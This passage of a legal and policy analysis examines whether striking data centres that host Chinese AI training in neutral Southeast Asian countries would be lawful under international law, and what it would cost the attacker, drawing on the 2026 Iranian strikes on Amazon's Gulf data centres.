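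Osirak is a limited precedent because the Security Council is a political body, and its vote does not settle the law as a court's judgment might. The Council also imposed no sanctions on Israel, so Osirak is better evidence of what governments consider lawful than of what they will punish.

#### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Some governments claim a right to use force in a country that has not attacked them if an armed group is attacking them from there. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, the attacked country may act without the host country's consent if the host will not or cannot stop the group. The United States relied on this idea when it entered Pakistan in 2011 to capture or kill Osama bin Laden. Russia used it to justify force against Chechen rebels in Georgia, Israel against Hezbollah in Lebanon, and Turkey against Kurdish fighters in Iraq.

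Deeks found 39 cases over nearly two centuries in which a state used force on another's territory, without consent, after attacks that came mainly from an armed group or a third state. Deeks thought the doctrine was too vague to restrain states much, and used past practice to propose conditions for applying it. The victim state should first seek the host's consent or cooperation, ask it to deal with the threat and give it reasonable time to do so. It should also assess how much control the host has over the area, whether the host's own plan would work and the two states' past dealings.

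A growing number of states accept the doctrine (Deeks, *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*), but scholars still debate whether it has become customary law, which binds states through their general practice. *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022) describes opponents who think it has no place in existing international law. One objection, set out at Just Security, an online law journal, is that the doctrine's supporters have not explained what happens to the host state's rights. For example, they have not explained whether Syria may lawfully shoot at American aircraft if the doctrine allows those aircraft to bomb a site there.

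The International Court of Justice has not settled whether attacks by irregular forces can give rise to a right of self-defence. In 2004 it rejected an Israeli claim of self-defence, partly because Israel had not attributed the terrorist attacks to a state. In 2005, in a case between Congo and Uganda, it left the question open for large attacks.

Commercial model training would not meet the doctrine's test, even if the doctrine were good law. The doctrine applies only after an armed attack, and a company that trains a model on rented chips in Johor has not carried one out. Deeks also assumes that the group is ready to strike again, but here there would be no earlier attack to repeat.

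The host state's position would also weaken the attacker's case. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine arose from cases in which a weak or hostile government typically let fighters operate from remote areas. Malaysia has full control of Johor, and it quickly told data centre operators to comply with the November 2026 rule. A state that had not asked Malaysia to act would have little basis for calling it unwilling, and if the attacker were the United States, it could use export licences before resorting to force.

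The doctrine could apply to a data centre if, for example, an armed group rented chips in Malaysia and used them to run AI agents that were killing people in another country. That country would have suffered an attack from Malaysian territory and could claim a right to act if Malaysia refused to close the group's account. Its claim would depend on what the group was doing with the AI model, not on how capable the model was.

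### In a war between the United States and China

If China attacked the United States or an ally, the United States could use force against China in self-defence. That would not automatically entitle it to attack a neutral Malaysia. The main treaty on neutrality in land warfare is the *Convention respecting the rights and duties of neutral powers and persons* (1907), usually called Hague Convention V, which the United States ratified in 1909. The treaty applies only between its parties, but lawyers generally treat its central rules as customary law.

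Article 1 states that neutral territory is "inviolable". Countries at war may not move troops or munitions across it, recruit fighters there or set up military communications stations. Article 5 requires the neutral state to prevent these acts. In return for staying out of the war, the neutral state can expect no fighting on its territory.

#### Must Malaysia treat both sides alike?

Some scholars think the UN Charter has changed this bargain. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that states may now send weapons to the victim of an unlawful attack without breaching neutrality, as many have done for Ukraine. Others describe neutrality as optional. *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) defends the stricter view that states outside a war must normally remain neutral, even if they believe one side is fighting illegally. Tang mainly worries that governments would otherwise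 decide for themselves who deserves help.

This dispute affects whether a host country can cut off only its Chinese tenants. If China had started the war, Hathaway and Shapiro's argument suggests that Malaysia could close Chinese accounts and keep serving American customers. In Tang's view, Malaysia would need a specific legal justification, such as a proportionate response to China's breach of one of the most basic rules of international law. That exception could matter because many lawyers count the ban on aggression among those rules.

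Tang thinks a state that helps a belligerent becomes a participant if its help amounts to a use of force. Hathaway and Shapiro think a state becomes a party only when it resorts to armed force itself. Under either view, Malaysia would not become a party to the war merely because a local company kept renting chips to Alibaba.

#### Are rented chips like telegraph cables?

Under Article 8 of the 1907 convention, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment in its territory, whoever owns them. If it does restrict their use, Article 9 requires it to restrict both sides equally and to ensure that private cable owners do the same.

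The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is an influential but non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. Most of its experts thought this rule also allowed a belligerent to use a public network such as the internet for military purposes without violating neutrality. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) traces this argument to the 1907 convention. If the rule also covers rented computing, Malaysia would have no duty to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in Johor.

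The telegraph cable analogy works well for the cables that connect a Chinese company to Johor, but less well for the chips. A telegraph cable delivers messages unchanged, while a cluster of chips is closer to a workshop because it uses data to produce something new, such as a trained model or a list of possible military targets.

Public access is another difference. At the 1907 conference, Colonel Borel explained that the rule concerned cables and equipment whose operation "has the character of a public service". Ordinary cloud rental could fit that description because anyone can open an account, but it is much harder to apply to a cluster that an intermediary bought for one Chinese customer.

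Cordey and Kohler point out that if the analogy applies to Article 8, it should logically apply to Article 9 too. If Oracle then closed ByteDance's account in Johor on Washington's orders but kept serving American customers, Malaysia might have to make Oracle treat both sides alike. The countries that have published positions on cyber neutrality do not appear to have gone that far with private cloud contracts, which suggests the analogy is incomplete.

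Rejecting the analogy would not oblige a neutral state to cut China off. Switzerland's delegation noted in 1907 that Articles 6 to 9 clarified the law and were not a complete list of what neutrals may tolerate. Under Article 7, a neutral state need not stop private companies from exporting weapons to a belligerent. It would be odd if a Malaysian company could sell China ammunition but not rent it computing power for a chatbot. But Article 7 concerns goods that leave the country, while a rented cluster keeps running for the customer on neutral soil.

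Cyber Law Toolkit's *Neutrality* collects the positions of several governments that distinguish military from civilian use of digital infrastructure. France thinks that a neutral state must prevent belligerent states from using digital infrastructure on its territory, except for communication. The Czech Republic says that a neutral state may not let a belligerent use such infrastructure for military purposes, except for public networks like the internet. The Czech Republic also considers infrastructure neutral whatever the nationality of its owner, as long as the belligerents are not using it to wage war. On that view, a data centre in Johor would be neutral even if Alibaba owned it, as long as it did only civilian work.

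Few governments have discussed AI computing specifically, so the answers in the table are rough judgements about how these rules and positions would probably apply.

| What happens in the neutral country | Closest rule | Must the host stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese forces send messages over the public internet | Article 8 on cables | No |
| A Chinese company trains a commercial model on rented chips | Articles 7 and 8, by analogy | Probably not |
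| Chinese forces use a rented cluster to choose military targets | Articles 3 and 5, on military communications stations | Probably, once it knows |
| Chinese forces launch destructive cyberattacks from a data centre | The duty to prevent hostile acts from neutral territory | Yes, once it knows and can act |

A neutral state has to act only once it knows its territory is being misused, and host governments often cannot tell who is using a data centre. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a neutral state need not monitor its networks constantly. It knows of an operation if its own agencies detect it or if the injured belligerent credibly informs it. Some states, including Austria, would also hold it responsible for what it should have known. To hold Malaysia to its duties, the United States would therefore have to share evidence, which it reportedly did not do in the Megaspeed investigation.

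A host country that wanted to avoid the question could close its data centres to both sides. The United States did something similar in 1914, when it was neutral and required all wireless messages to be sent without codes. The rule applied equally to Britain and Germany but favoured Britain, which still had secure cables. A Malaysian ban on renting large clusters to anyone from a country at war would likewise hurt China more than the United States, because American companies have far more computing at home. Malaysia would also lose much of the rest of its data centre business.

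#### What could the United States do if the host failed in its duties?

The older law might allow a belligerent to use force. Deeks cites American, British and Canadian military manuals that allow a belligerent to attack enemy forces on neutral territory if the neutral state is unwilling or too weak to stop them from misusing it. The San Remo Manual, which experts drafted in 1995 for war at sea, adds further conditions. The injured side must notify the neutral state and give it a reasonable time to act. The violation must pose a serious and immediate threat, no other timely solution may be available, and the force must be strictly necessary.

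Tang thinks the UN Charter has ended this right and that the injured belligerent may not bomb a neutral country for breaching neutrality. It may still protest, go to an international court or take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts, short of force, that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Ingber, another scholar, goes further and considers neutrality law itself dangerous because states can misuse it as an excuse for force. The Tallinn experts would let an injured state respond if a neutral fails to end hostile cyber operations from its territory, but the Cyber Law Toolkit notes that any force must still comply with the Charter.

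Even the older right would rarely cover commercial AI. The manuals concern enemy troops using neutral territory to fight or shelter from attack, and they do not allow a belligerent to attack every foreign company whose work might help its enemy.

An episode from the First World War shows another way to respond. After Britain cut Germany's transatlantic cable, neutral Sweden disguised German telegrams in its own code and sent them through British-controlled lines. Britain discovered this, complained and slowed all Swedish traffic. When the messages took a more roundabout route, Britain found them again but tolerated them. Cordey and Kohler give no indication that Britain considered attacking Swedish telegraph offices. Britain also learned a good deal by reading German messages on neutral lines, which may be one reason to leave a rival's connections open.

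### Can a data centre with many tenants be a military target?

If the United States had a lawful basis for using force on Malaysian soil, it would also have to show that the data centre was a military objective. The law treats every other object as civilian and forbids attacks on it. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

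A commercial data centre can meet this definition. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, which examines Iran's strikes in the Gulf in March 2026, lists storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and running military AI among the uses that could qualify. A data centre's status depends on the work done in that particular building. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough, because the army's work might be done in a different building or country.

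A building can be a target because a military is using it or will use it, but not because a military used it in the past. If the Chinese military had trained a model in Johor and taken it home, the building would no longer be a target on that basis. Future use needs to be close to certain. A cluster training a model that the Chinese military had ordered might qualify, but one training a commercial chatbot would not qualify merely because the military might adapt the model later or because Chinese law could compel the developer to help.

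#### How close must the link to the fighting be?

The United States takes a broader view than most countries of what counts as a military contribution. According to the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate". The United States has long included objects that sustain an enemy's ability to wage war, including exports that pay for the war. The usual example is cotton, which Union forces destroyed during the American Civil War because its sale financed the Confederacy.

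Other experts require a closer connection because they worry that almost anything in a modern economy helps to sustain a war. A study group of the International Law Association refers to a "proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". On a very broad reading of the American view, an attacker might try to justify striking a data centre in Johor because it earned advertising revenue for ByteDance, whose taxes helped to pay for the war. But the attacker would still have to show a definite military advantage. The American manual excludes advantages that are "merely hypothetical or speculative", and most hopes of slowing China's AI progress by destroying one commercial cluster would fall into that category.

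Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that a data centre used solely or mainly for military purposes is a lawful target. Buzatu (2026) writes in *Bombing Clouds* that commercial data centres supporting military AI may also qualify in some circumstances. But SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, says data centres should not count as lawful targets. That rule would protect the many civilians who depend on them, but it would also let an army protect its computing by putting it in the same data centres.

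Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must treat it as civilian. The US Defense Department's manual contains a similar presumption. The attacker would therefore have to find out who uses a data centre before striking it, which would be a serious obstacle in Southeast Asia, where the tenants of nearly a third of data centre capacity are unknown.

#### What about the other tenants?

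Cloud providers usually separate their customers with software. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that military and civilian data may still be on the same physical machines. On the prevailing view, if one customer's military work makes the building a military objective, the whole building becomes a lawful target.

The attacker must then apply the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio between the two, and the assessment depends on what the attacker could reasonably have known beforehand.

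Suppose a building in Johor has ten halls. The Chinese military uses one, and Malaysian banks, shops and a hospital group use the others. If an attacker could not hit only part of the building, the United States and Israel would treat all of it as a single military objective, so they would not count damage to the other nine halls. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to any servers in those halls that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. Under both approaches, the attacker must count harm to people in the building and damage to neighbouring buildings.

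The attacker must also count some indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients that would foreseeably follow if the hospitals lost their records. Mere inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance, does not count. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a computer system's function counts when it leads to no injury or physical damage, and about whether data are an "object" that the law protects.

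The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. If it could end the military use by persuading the server owner to close an account, bombing the building would be very hard to justify. The military advantage of an attack might be small if the Chinese military kept copies of its data elsewhere and could move the work. It would be greater if the chips were scarce and the military had no good substitute.

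The technicians are civilians. *Clouds of war*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), considers whether data centre staff could lose their protection from attack by directly participating in hostilities. Replacing a broken fan in a building where one tenant is military seems very unlikely to count as direct participation.

### A cyber operation that causes damage in the host country

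A state might prefer a cyber operation against a data centre to an air strike, because it would risk no pilots and might hope to remain unidentified. Whether the operation is lawful depends mainly on what it does, and keeping it secret would not make it lawful if it were otherwise unlawful.

If a cyber operation physically destroys equipment on a significant scale, most lawyers would treat it much like a bombing, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter would apply. A serious enough operation would also be an armed attack, and the host state would have the right to defend itself by force. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03* cites the usual test of an operation's "scale and effects". Some of the Tallinn Manual experts would also count operations that severely disrupt critical infrastructure without destroying anything as armed attacks, but others disagreed.

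An operation that erased a training run and left the chips intact would be harder to classify. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 23* explains that a state has authority over the cyber infrastructure on its territory, including private infrastructure. The Tallinn experts treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break without using force. On their view, an operation that caused damage or a lasting loss of function in Johor could violate Malaysia's sovereignty, even though the data belonged to a Chinese company.

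The United Kingdom disagrees. Since 2018 it has treated sovereignty as a general principle from which other rules follow, not as a separate rule about cyber operations. On this view, an operation in Johor would be unlawful only if it broke another rule, such as the ban on force or the ban on coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Governments that accept this can quietly interfere more freely, but they would have to accept similar interference with data centres on their own soil.

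An attacker could justify a non-forcible operation as a countermeasure only in response to an earlier breach of international law. A Chinese company does not put China or Malaysia in breach by renting chips to train a commercial model. Refusing an export licence generally requires no earlier breach, because states may take unfriendly steps that are lawful in themselves.

If the operation were aimed at an armed group, the "unwilling or unable" argument would again be relevant. Deeks (2013) argues that if Israel wanted to act against Hezbollah in Turkey, a country with which it is not at war, it would need Turkey's consent or a finding that Turkey was unwilling or unable to suppress the threat.

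#### Neutral countries and spill-over

In a war between the United States and China, the Tallinn Manual would prohibit either side from directing cyber operations against infrastructure in a neutral country. Its experts were less certain about unintended damage, as when an American operation against military servers in Shanghai also disables machines in Johor because the two sites share software. They thought foreseeable spill-over might breach neutrality, but that each case would need its own assessment and that states would probably tolerate trivial effects.

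France says that belligerents must not harm digital infrastructure in neutral countries, and Switzerland and Romania take similar positions. Costa Rica would also bar operations reasonably expected to cause incidental harm there. The United States told the International Court of Justice in 1995, in a case about nuclear weapons, that neutral states could not expect to escape all the effects of war. The Cyber Law Toolkit cites this as an alternative view. That view could excuse some accidental damage in Johor, but not an operation aimed at Johor.

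Israel has questioned whether the rule on neutral territory applies to cyberspace at all. It argues that the rule already differs between land, sea and air, since troops may not cross neutral land but warships may pass through neutral waters. Governments also disagree about routing an operation through a neutral country's networks. The United States generally considers it lawful to use public communications infrastructure, and France accepts it if the neutral state suffers no effects. Denmark assumes that belligerents may not use infrastructure in a neutral state for acts of war.

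These disagreements matter more for data passing through Malaysia than for damage done there. A packet of data may cross a dozen countries without anyone choosing the route, so a strict ban on such transit would be hard to obey. A state that disables a particular cluster in Johor doesn't face this difficulty, because it has chosen its target.

Cordey and Kohler, who treat neutrality law as part of the law of armed conflict, reported in 2021 that China was among the states contesting whether the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace. If China kept to that position, it would have difficulty invoking neutrality to protect its companies' work in Johor from a cyber operation. Malaysia could still object to damage on its territory, regardless of whose model the chips had been training.

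## What would an attack on a host country's soil cost the attacker?

An attack on a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia would probably harm the attacker more than the Chinese company renting the chips. The host country, which had stayed out of the dispute, would now have its own grievance. Investors from several other countries would lose property, and China would have a reason to strike American data centres abroad. If the attacker were the United States, it would also lose the help of governments that its export controls depend on.

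The attacker would gain little by comparison. Based on figures from the Institute for Progress, about 15 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies is in Southeast Asia. If an attacker destroyed all of it and touched nothing in China, a job that would have used all of the companies' compute for 100 days would take about 118 days.

### Where the host countries stand

The table shows how each host might react, inferred from treaties and official statements. A government's choice would also depend on who had attacked and why.

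| Host | Formal ties | Likely reaction to an attack on its soil (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Gives US forces access to its bases; belongs to the Five Power Defence Arrangements | Condemns any attacker, and reconsiders US access if the attacker is American |
| Malaysia | Belongs to the Five Power Defence Arrangements; allied with neither power | Goes to the UN, consults its partners and stops helping the attacker |
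| Thailand | US treaty ally, but also buys Chinese weapons | Asks Washington for protection, or breaks with it if Washington attacked |
| Indonesia | No alliances | Condemns any attacker and seeks support from other non-aligned states |
| Japan | US treaty ally with large American bases | Expects the United States to defend it |

Singapore has close military ties with the United States but no mutual defence treaty. Under a 1990 agreement, US forces use Singapore's military facilities for transit and logistics, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2019) from Singapore's Ministry of Defence. The two governments renewed the agreement in 2019, giving US forces access to naval and air bases until 2035, Sim reported in the *South China Morning Post* that year.

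Singapore would not necessarily side with Washington, even so. In May 2026 its defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, said Singapore was neither for nor against either power but was "pro Asean" (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), according to the local news site Mothership (2026). Singapore has also opposed the United States over the use of force before, despite their friendship. After the United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and vetoed a Security Council resolution about it, the UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9, with Singapore in the majority. An attack on Johor would worry Singapore far more than the invasion of Grenada did, because Johor is just across a narrow strait.

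Malaysia and Singapore belong to the Five Power Defence Arrangements, made in 1971 with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. If anyone attacks or threatens either country, the five governments must immediately consult on what joint or separate action to take. They have no duty to fight, but if the United States bombed a building in Johor, Britain and Australia would have to discuss with Malaysia how to respond to an attack by their own closest ally.

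Thailand has been an American treaty ally since the Manila Pact of 1954. Japan's treaty of 1960 is stronger, because it commits the United States to act if anyone attacks territory under Japanese administration. A state that destroyed Tencent's rented chips in Japan could therefore find itself at war with the United States. An American attack on either ally is very hard to imagine, since Washington could ask the host government to close the account instead. The United States must also consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from its Japanese bases for purposes other than defending Japan, so Tokyo could object to their use in an attack on Southeast Asia.

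Indonesia helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961 and still avoids alliances. In 1971 it joined Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines in declaring that Southeast Asia should be free from interference by outside powers. The United States and China have both since joined ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, whose members promise not to use force against one another. Neither document is a strong constraint. Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the treaty, fought each other in 2025. ASEAN decides by consensus, so its collective response to an attack would probably be a statement, though individual members could do more, such as closing their ports and airspace to the attacker's forces.

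Host governments also have a commercial reason to react strongly. Their professed neutrality has helped attract billions of dollars in pledges from both American and Chinese technology companies, as Wen (2026) notes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*. A government that barely responded to an attack would show those investors that its neutrality was worth little.

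### Whose property and services would be hit?

The Chinese tenant may own nothing in the building. In Jakarta, for instance, the loss from an attack would fall mainly on Indosat and its Qatari investors, not on INF Tech. Qatar hosts one of the most important American air bases in the Middle East, so an American attack would damage the property of a country whose help the US Air Force needs.

In Johor, ByteDance uses a cluster that Oracle runs. If the US government attacked it, it would be destroying an American company's business to deny ByteDance a service that Oracle could stop providing. American banks, private equity firms and state pension funds have invested in or lent to other data centres in the region. Property insurance usually excludes war damage, so these owners and lenders would probably bear much of the loss themselves.

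Local customers would suffer too. If the industry guesses Teoh reported are right, about 700 megawatts of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves customers outside the Chinese market. Much of that is colocation, so a bank may share a building and its power supply with a Chinese developer. Data centre districts also carry banking and telecommunications traffic for the wider region, so an attack in Malaysia could interrupt payments in Singapore.

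### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The nearest precedent is from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026. On 2 March, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A drone had also landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, water damage from firefighting and disrupted power, according to *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press story (Chan, 2026).

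*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the strikes were apparently the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in a war. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon Web Services (AWS), including an AI model for some intelligence tasks. But AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not known whether the strikes interrupted any military work.

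More attacks followed, though the evidence for some of them is weaker.

| Date in 2026 | Reported event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain | AWS confirmed it |
| 1 April | Iran strikes a site in Bahrain that hosts AWS equipment | Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire |
| 2 April | Iran strikes an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iran's claim |
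| July | Iran destroys the core of an AWS data centre in Bahrain | Iran's claim, which AWS had not confirmed by 22 July |

The April strike in Bahrain hit the premises of Batelco, the national telecommunications company, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center*. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, reports that the ministry confirmed the fire. Iran described the site as part of an American military effort, but the building belonged to Batelco, which also runs the country's telephones.

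#### How long were services down?

The first disruption reached ordinary customers within a day or so. The ride-hailing service Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay reported outages, and banks including Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD also had trouble, according to EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*. In an early report, Chan nonetheless described the disruption as local and limited, unlike the worldwide outages that AWS software faults had caused.

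AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery for the buildings (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). On 15 September, 28 weeks after its first statement, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three sites in the UAE, and that it was still working on the other two (AFP via Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). It plans to replace what it lost but gave no date (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

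Most customers had resumed operations long before then, because they had restored backups or copied their data to other countries. Those whose only copy was in Bahrain lost it. The damage there affected several of the separate groups of data centres that AWS uses to back one another up, which was more than the system was designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In March AWS had reported damage to only one facility in Bahrain, so later strikes may have caused some of the damage.

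If a data centre in Malaysia were attacked, a Chinese developer with a recent checkpoint in Shanghai would lose little training progress, but a Malaysian clinic that kept its only records in the same building could lose them all.

#### How did the host countries respond?

The UAE said at first that it had no part in the war. A source familiar with Emirati thinking told Axios that the country had faced 800 projectiles by 3 March (*UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads*, 2026). The foreign ministry reserved the right to self-defence but said the UAE had not changed its defensive posture.

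After Bahrain took the matter to the UN, the Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817* (2026) on 11 March. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on six Gulf states and Jordan "in the strongest terms", called them a breach of international law and affirmed the right of self-defence. It had 135 sponsors. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained, as Arab News reported in *UN Security Council adopts resolution demanding end to Iran strikes* (2026). The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Iran's ambassador strongly criticised this omission, according to Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026).

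The UAE may then have joined the war. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that the UAE had bombed Iran in early April, hitting a refinery on Lavan Island. The UAE had not confirmed this and Reuters could not verify it, according to Aaj English's *UAE carried out military strikes on Iran* (2026). A later Journal report, summarised by the Israeli site Ynetnews, said that the Emirati strikes had begun near the start of the war and that the UAE had carried out one of them with Israel.

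If these reports are right, Iran's attacks helped to turn the UAE, which had called itself a bystander, into an enemy. But the data centres were a small part of what Iran hit. It also struck airports, energy plants and homes, and the UAE launched some of its strikes in response to attacks on its oil industry. Nobody can tell from this case how the UAE would have reacted if Iran had hit only two data centres.

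#### How does the Gulf differ from Southeast Asia?

Iran attacked the property of an American company that worked for the American military, in countries with American bases. An attacker in Johor would be targeting a Chinese tenant, probably by hitting machines that someone else owns, in a country with no Chinese bases. The link between the building and the enemy would be much weaker, and the host would find the attack harder to excuse.

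Iran was also already under attack and firing at the Gulf states for other reasons, so hitting two more targets added little to the consequences it faced. If Malaysia were at peace, an attack on one data centre would be the only violence on its soil, and the attacker would face the full diplomatic consequences for the sake of one cluster.

Unlike Iran, the United States could veto a Security Council resolution against its attack. But the veto would not stop most of the world's governments from condemning the attack, as they did after the invasion of Grenada, or prevent a host country from closing American bases on its soil.

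### Retaliation and American computing abroad

The last of Iran's claims is the most relevant to China. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to cease military operations, which Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed in *MFA Spokesperson's Comments on the situation in the Middle East* (2026). But in July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the central infrastructure of an AWS data centre in Bahrain. They called it retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction in Iran, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

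Whether or not the strike succeeded, the Guards were treating American computing in a third country as a fair target in return for an attack on a strategic project in Iran. China could use the same reasoning after an attack on its AI industry. Iran had also named 18 American technology and defence firms, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as "legitimate military targets", and China could copy that list. The Guards argued that American technology and AI companies were the main element in finding targets for assassination, Quartz reports.

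Epoch AI's percentages imply about 14.4 million H100 equivalents in the United States and 3.6 million outside both the United States and China. If Chinese companies use 1 million of those 3.6 million, 2.6 million remain. Even if American companies used all the rest, only about 15 per cent of the computing available to them would be exposed in third countries, compared with 23 or 36 per cent for Chinese companies.

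By that measure, the United States would lose less than China if each side destroyed the other's computing abroad. But American companies often own the buildings and machines they use abroad and sell services from them to local customers, while Chinese companies mostly rent. American companies would therefore lose capital and customers as well as computing time. They are also building more. Kahn reports that the Stargate campus planned for Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

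China would have reason not to bomb an American data centre in Malaysia, because doing so would turn Malaysia against Beijing just when Beijing most wanted its sympathy. After an attack on a rented cluster, China would more likely impose trade restrictions, as its commerce ministry threatened to do over the November rule alone, or retaliate directly against the attacker. The danger to American data centres in the region would rise sharply once a larger war had begun, especially if the United States had already attacked on neutral soil, because China could then say it was following the American example.

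Some analysts expect such attacks to spread in any case. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called the Gulf strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and said such attacks would not be limited to the Middle East. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, thinks local wars could become regional or even global as armies target the distant data centres that control their enemies' drones. Both forecasts are based on a single war, but if they are right, the state with the most data centres abroad has the most to lose.

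### Would host countries still work with Washington?

The war has unsettled the Gulf states' relations with the United States even though Iran did the damage. They are diversifying their defences, trade routes and diplomatic partners because American guarantees look less certain, according to *The Iran War Is Pushing the Gulf Beyond Washington* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The same unease shows in the title of an Arab Gulf States Institute analysis, *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary*. Salem (2026), in *The US will remain central to Gulf and Arab security*, expects the relationship to survive on different terms. These are commentators' views, and the UAE's reported strikes on Iran suggest the war also drew at least one Gulf state closer to Washington for a time.

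A country that is attacked tends to turn against the attacker, and it may also doubt the protector that failed to prevent the attack. In Johor, the United States would be the attacker and could not also act as Malaysia's protector. Malaysia might then turn to China for air defences, investment and chips.

Washington would quickly feel the loss of a host country's cooperation because its controls rely on local help, including Malaysia's export permits for American chips. After an American attack, a Malaysian minister who gave Washington a list of data centre tenants would seem to be helping it choose the next target. A single strike could therefore damage a system of controls that covers more than a hundred data centre projects in Malaysia alone.

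An attack might help Washington in some places, because a smaller host that had watched its neighbour being attacked might expel its Chinese tenants to avoid the same fate. But the threat of losing its chip supply could have persuaded it to do that without anyone being killed. It could also respond by protecting its data centres better. The UAE is considering building some underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

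### Does foreign soil protect Chinese computing?

These consequences support the claim that Chinese companies are safer from attack in Johor than in Shanghai. An attacker already at war with China would face few further consequences for striking one more building in China, but its first strike in Malaysia would involve a new country, that country's defence partners and the owners of the property.

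Washington would rarely need force to cut off a Chinese tenant's computing, because it can use licences and pressure on server owners. The political damage from attacking a host country would therefore rarely protect the tenant from losing access.

Hidden tenants do little to change this. An intermediary might conceal a Chinese developer from the American authorities for years, but an attacker would have the same difficulty finding it. An attacker that could identify the right building could usually also tell the owner or the host government which customer to remove. Evidence too weak to persuade them would probably also be too weak to justify an attack.

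Foreign soil protects a data centre better against a state that has no influence over American chips. If Washington and the host both refused to act, such a state would have to either accept the situation or face the full consequences of attacking. The United States would be in a similar position if a host refused to close a Chinese-owned data centre that ran on Chinese chips.

In March 2026, Iran had no export licences to withhold from Amazon and no way to make the UAE or Bahrain close the American military's cloud accounts. It was already at war and firing at both countries, and it attacked Amazon's data centres there despite the consequences. Their location on foreign soil did not protect them, and it would not reliably protect Chinese computing from an enemy in the same situation.
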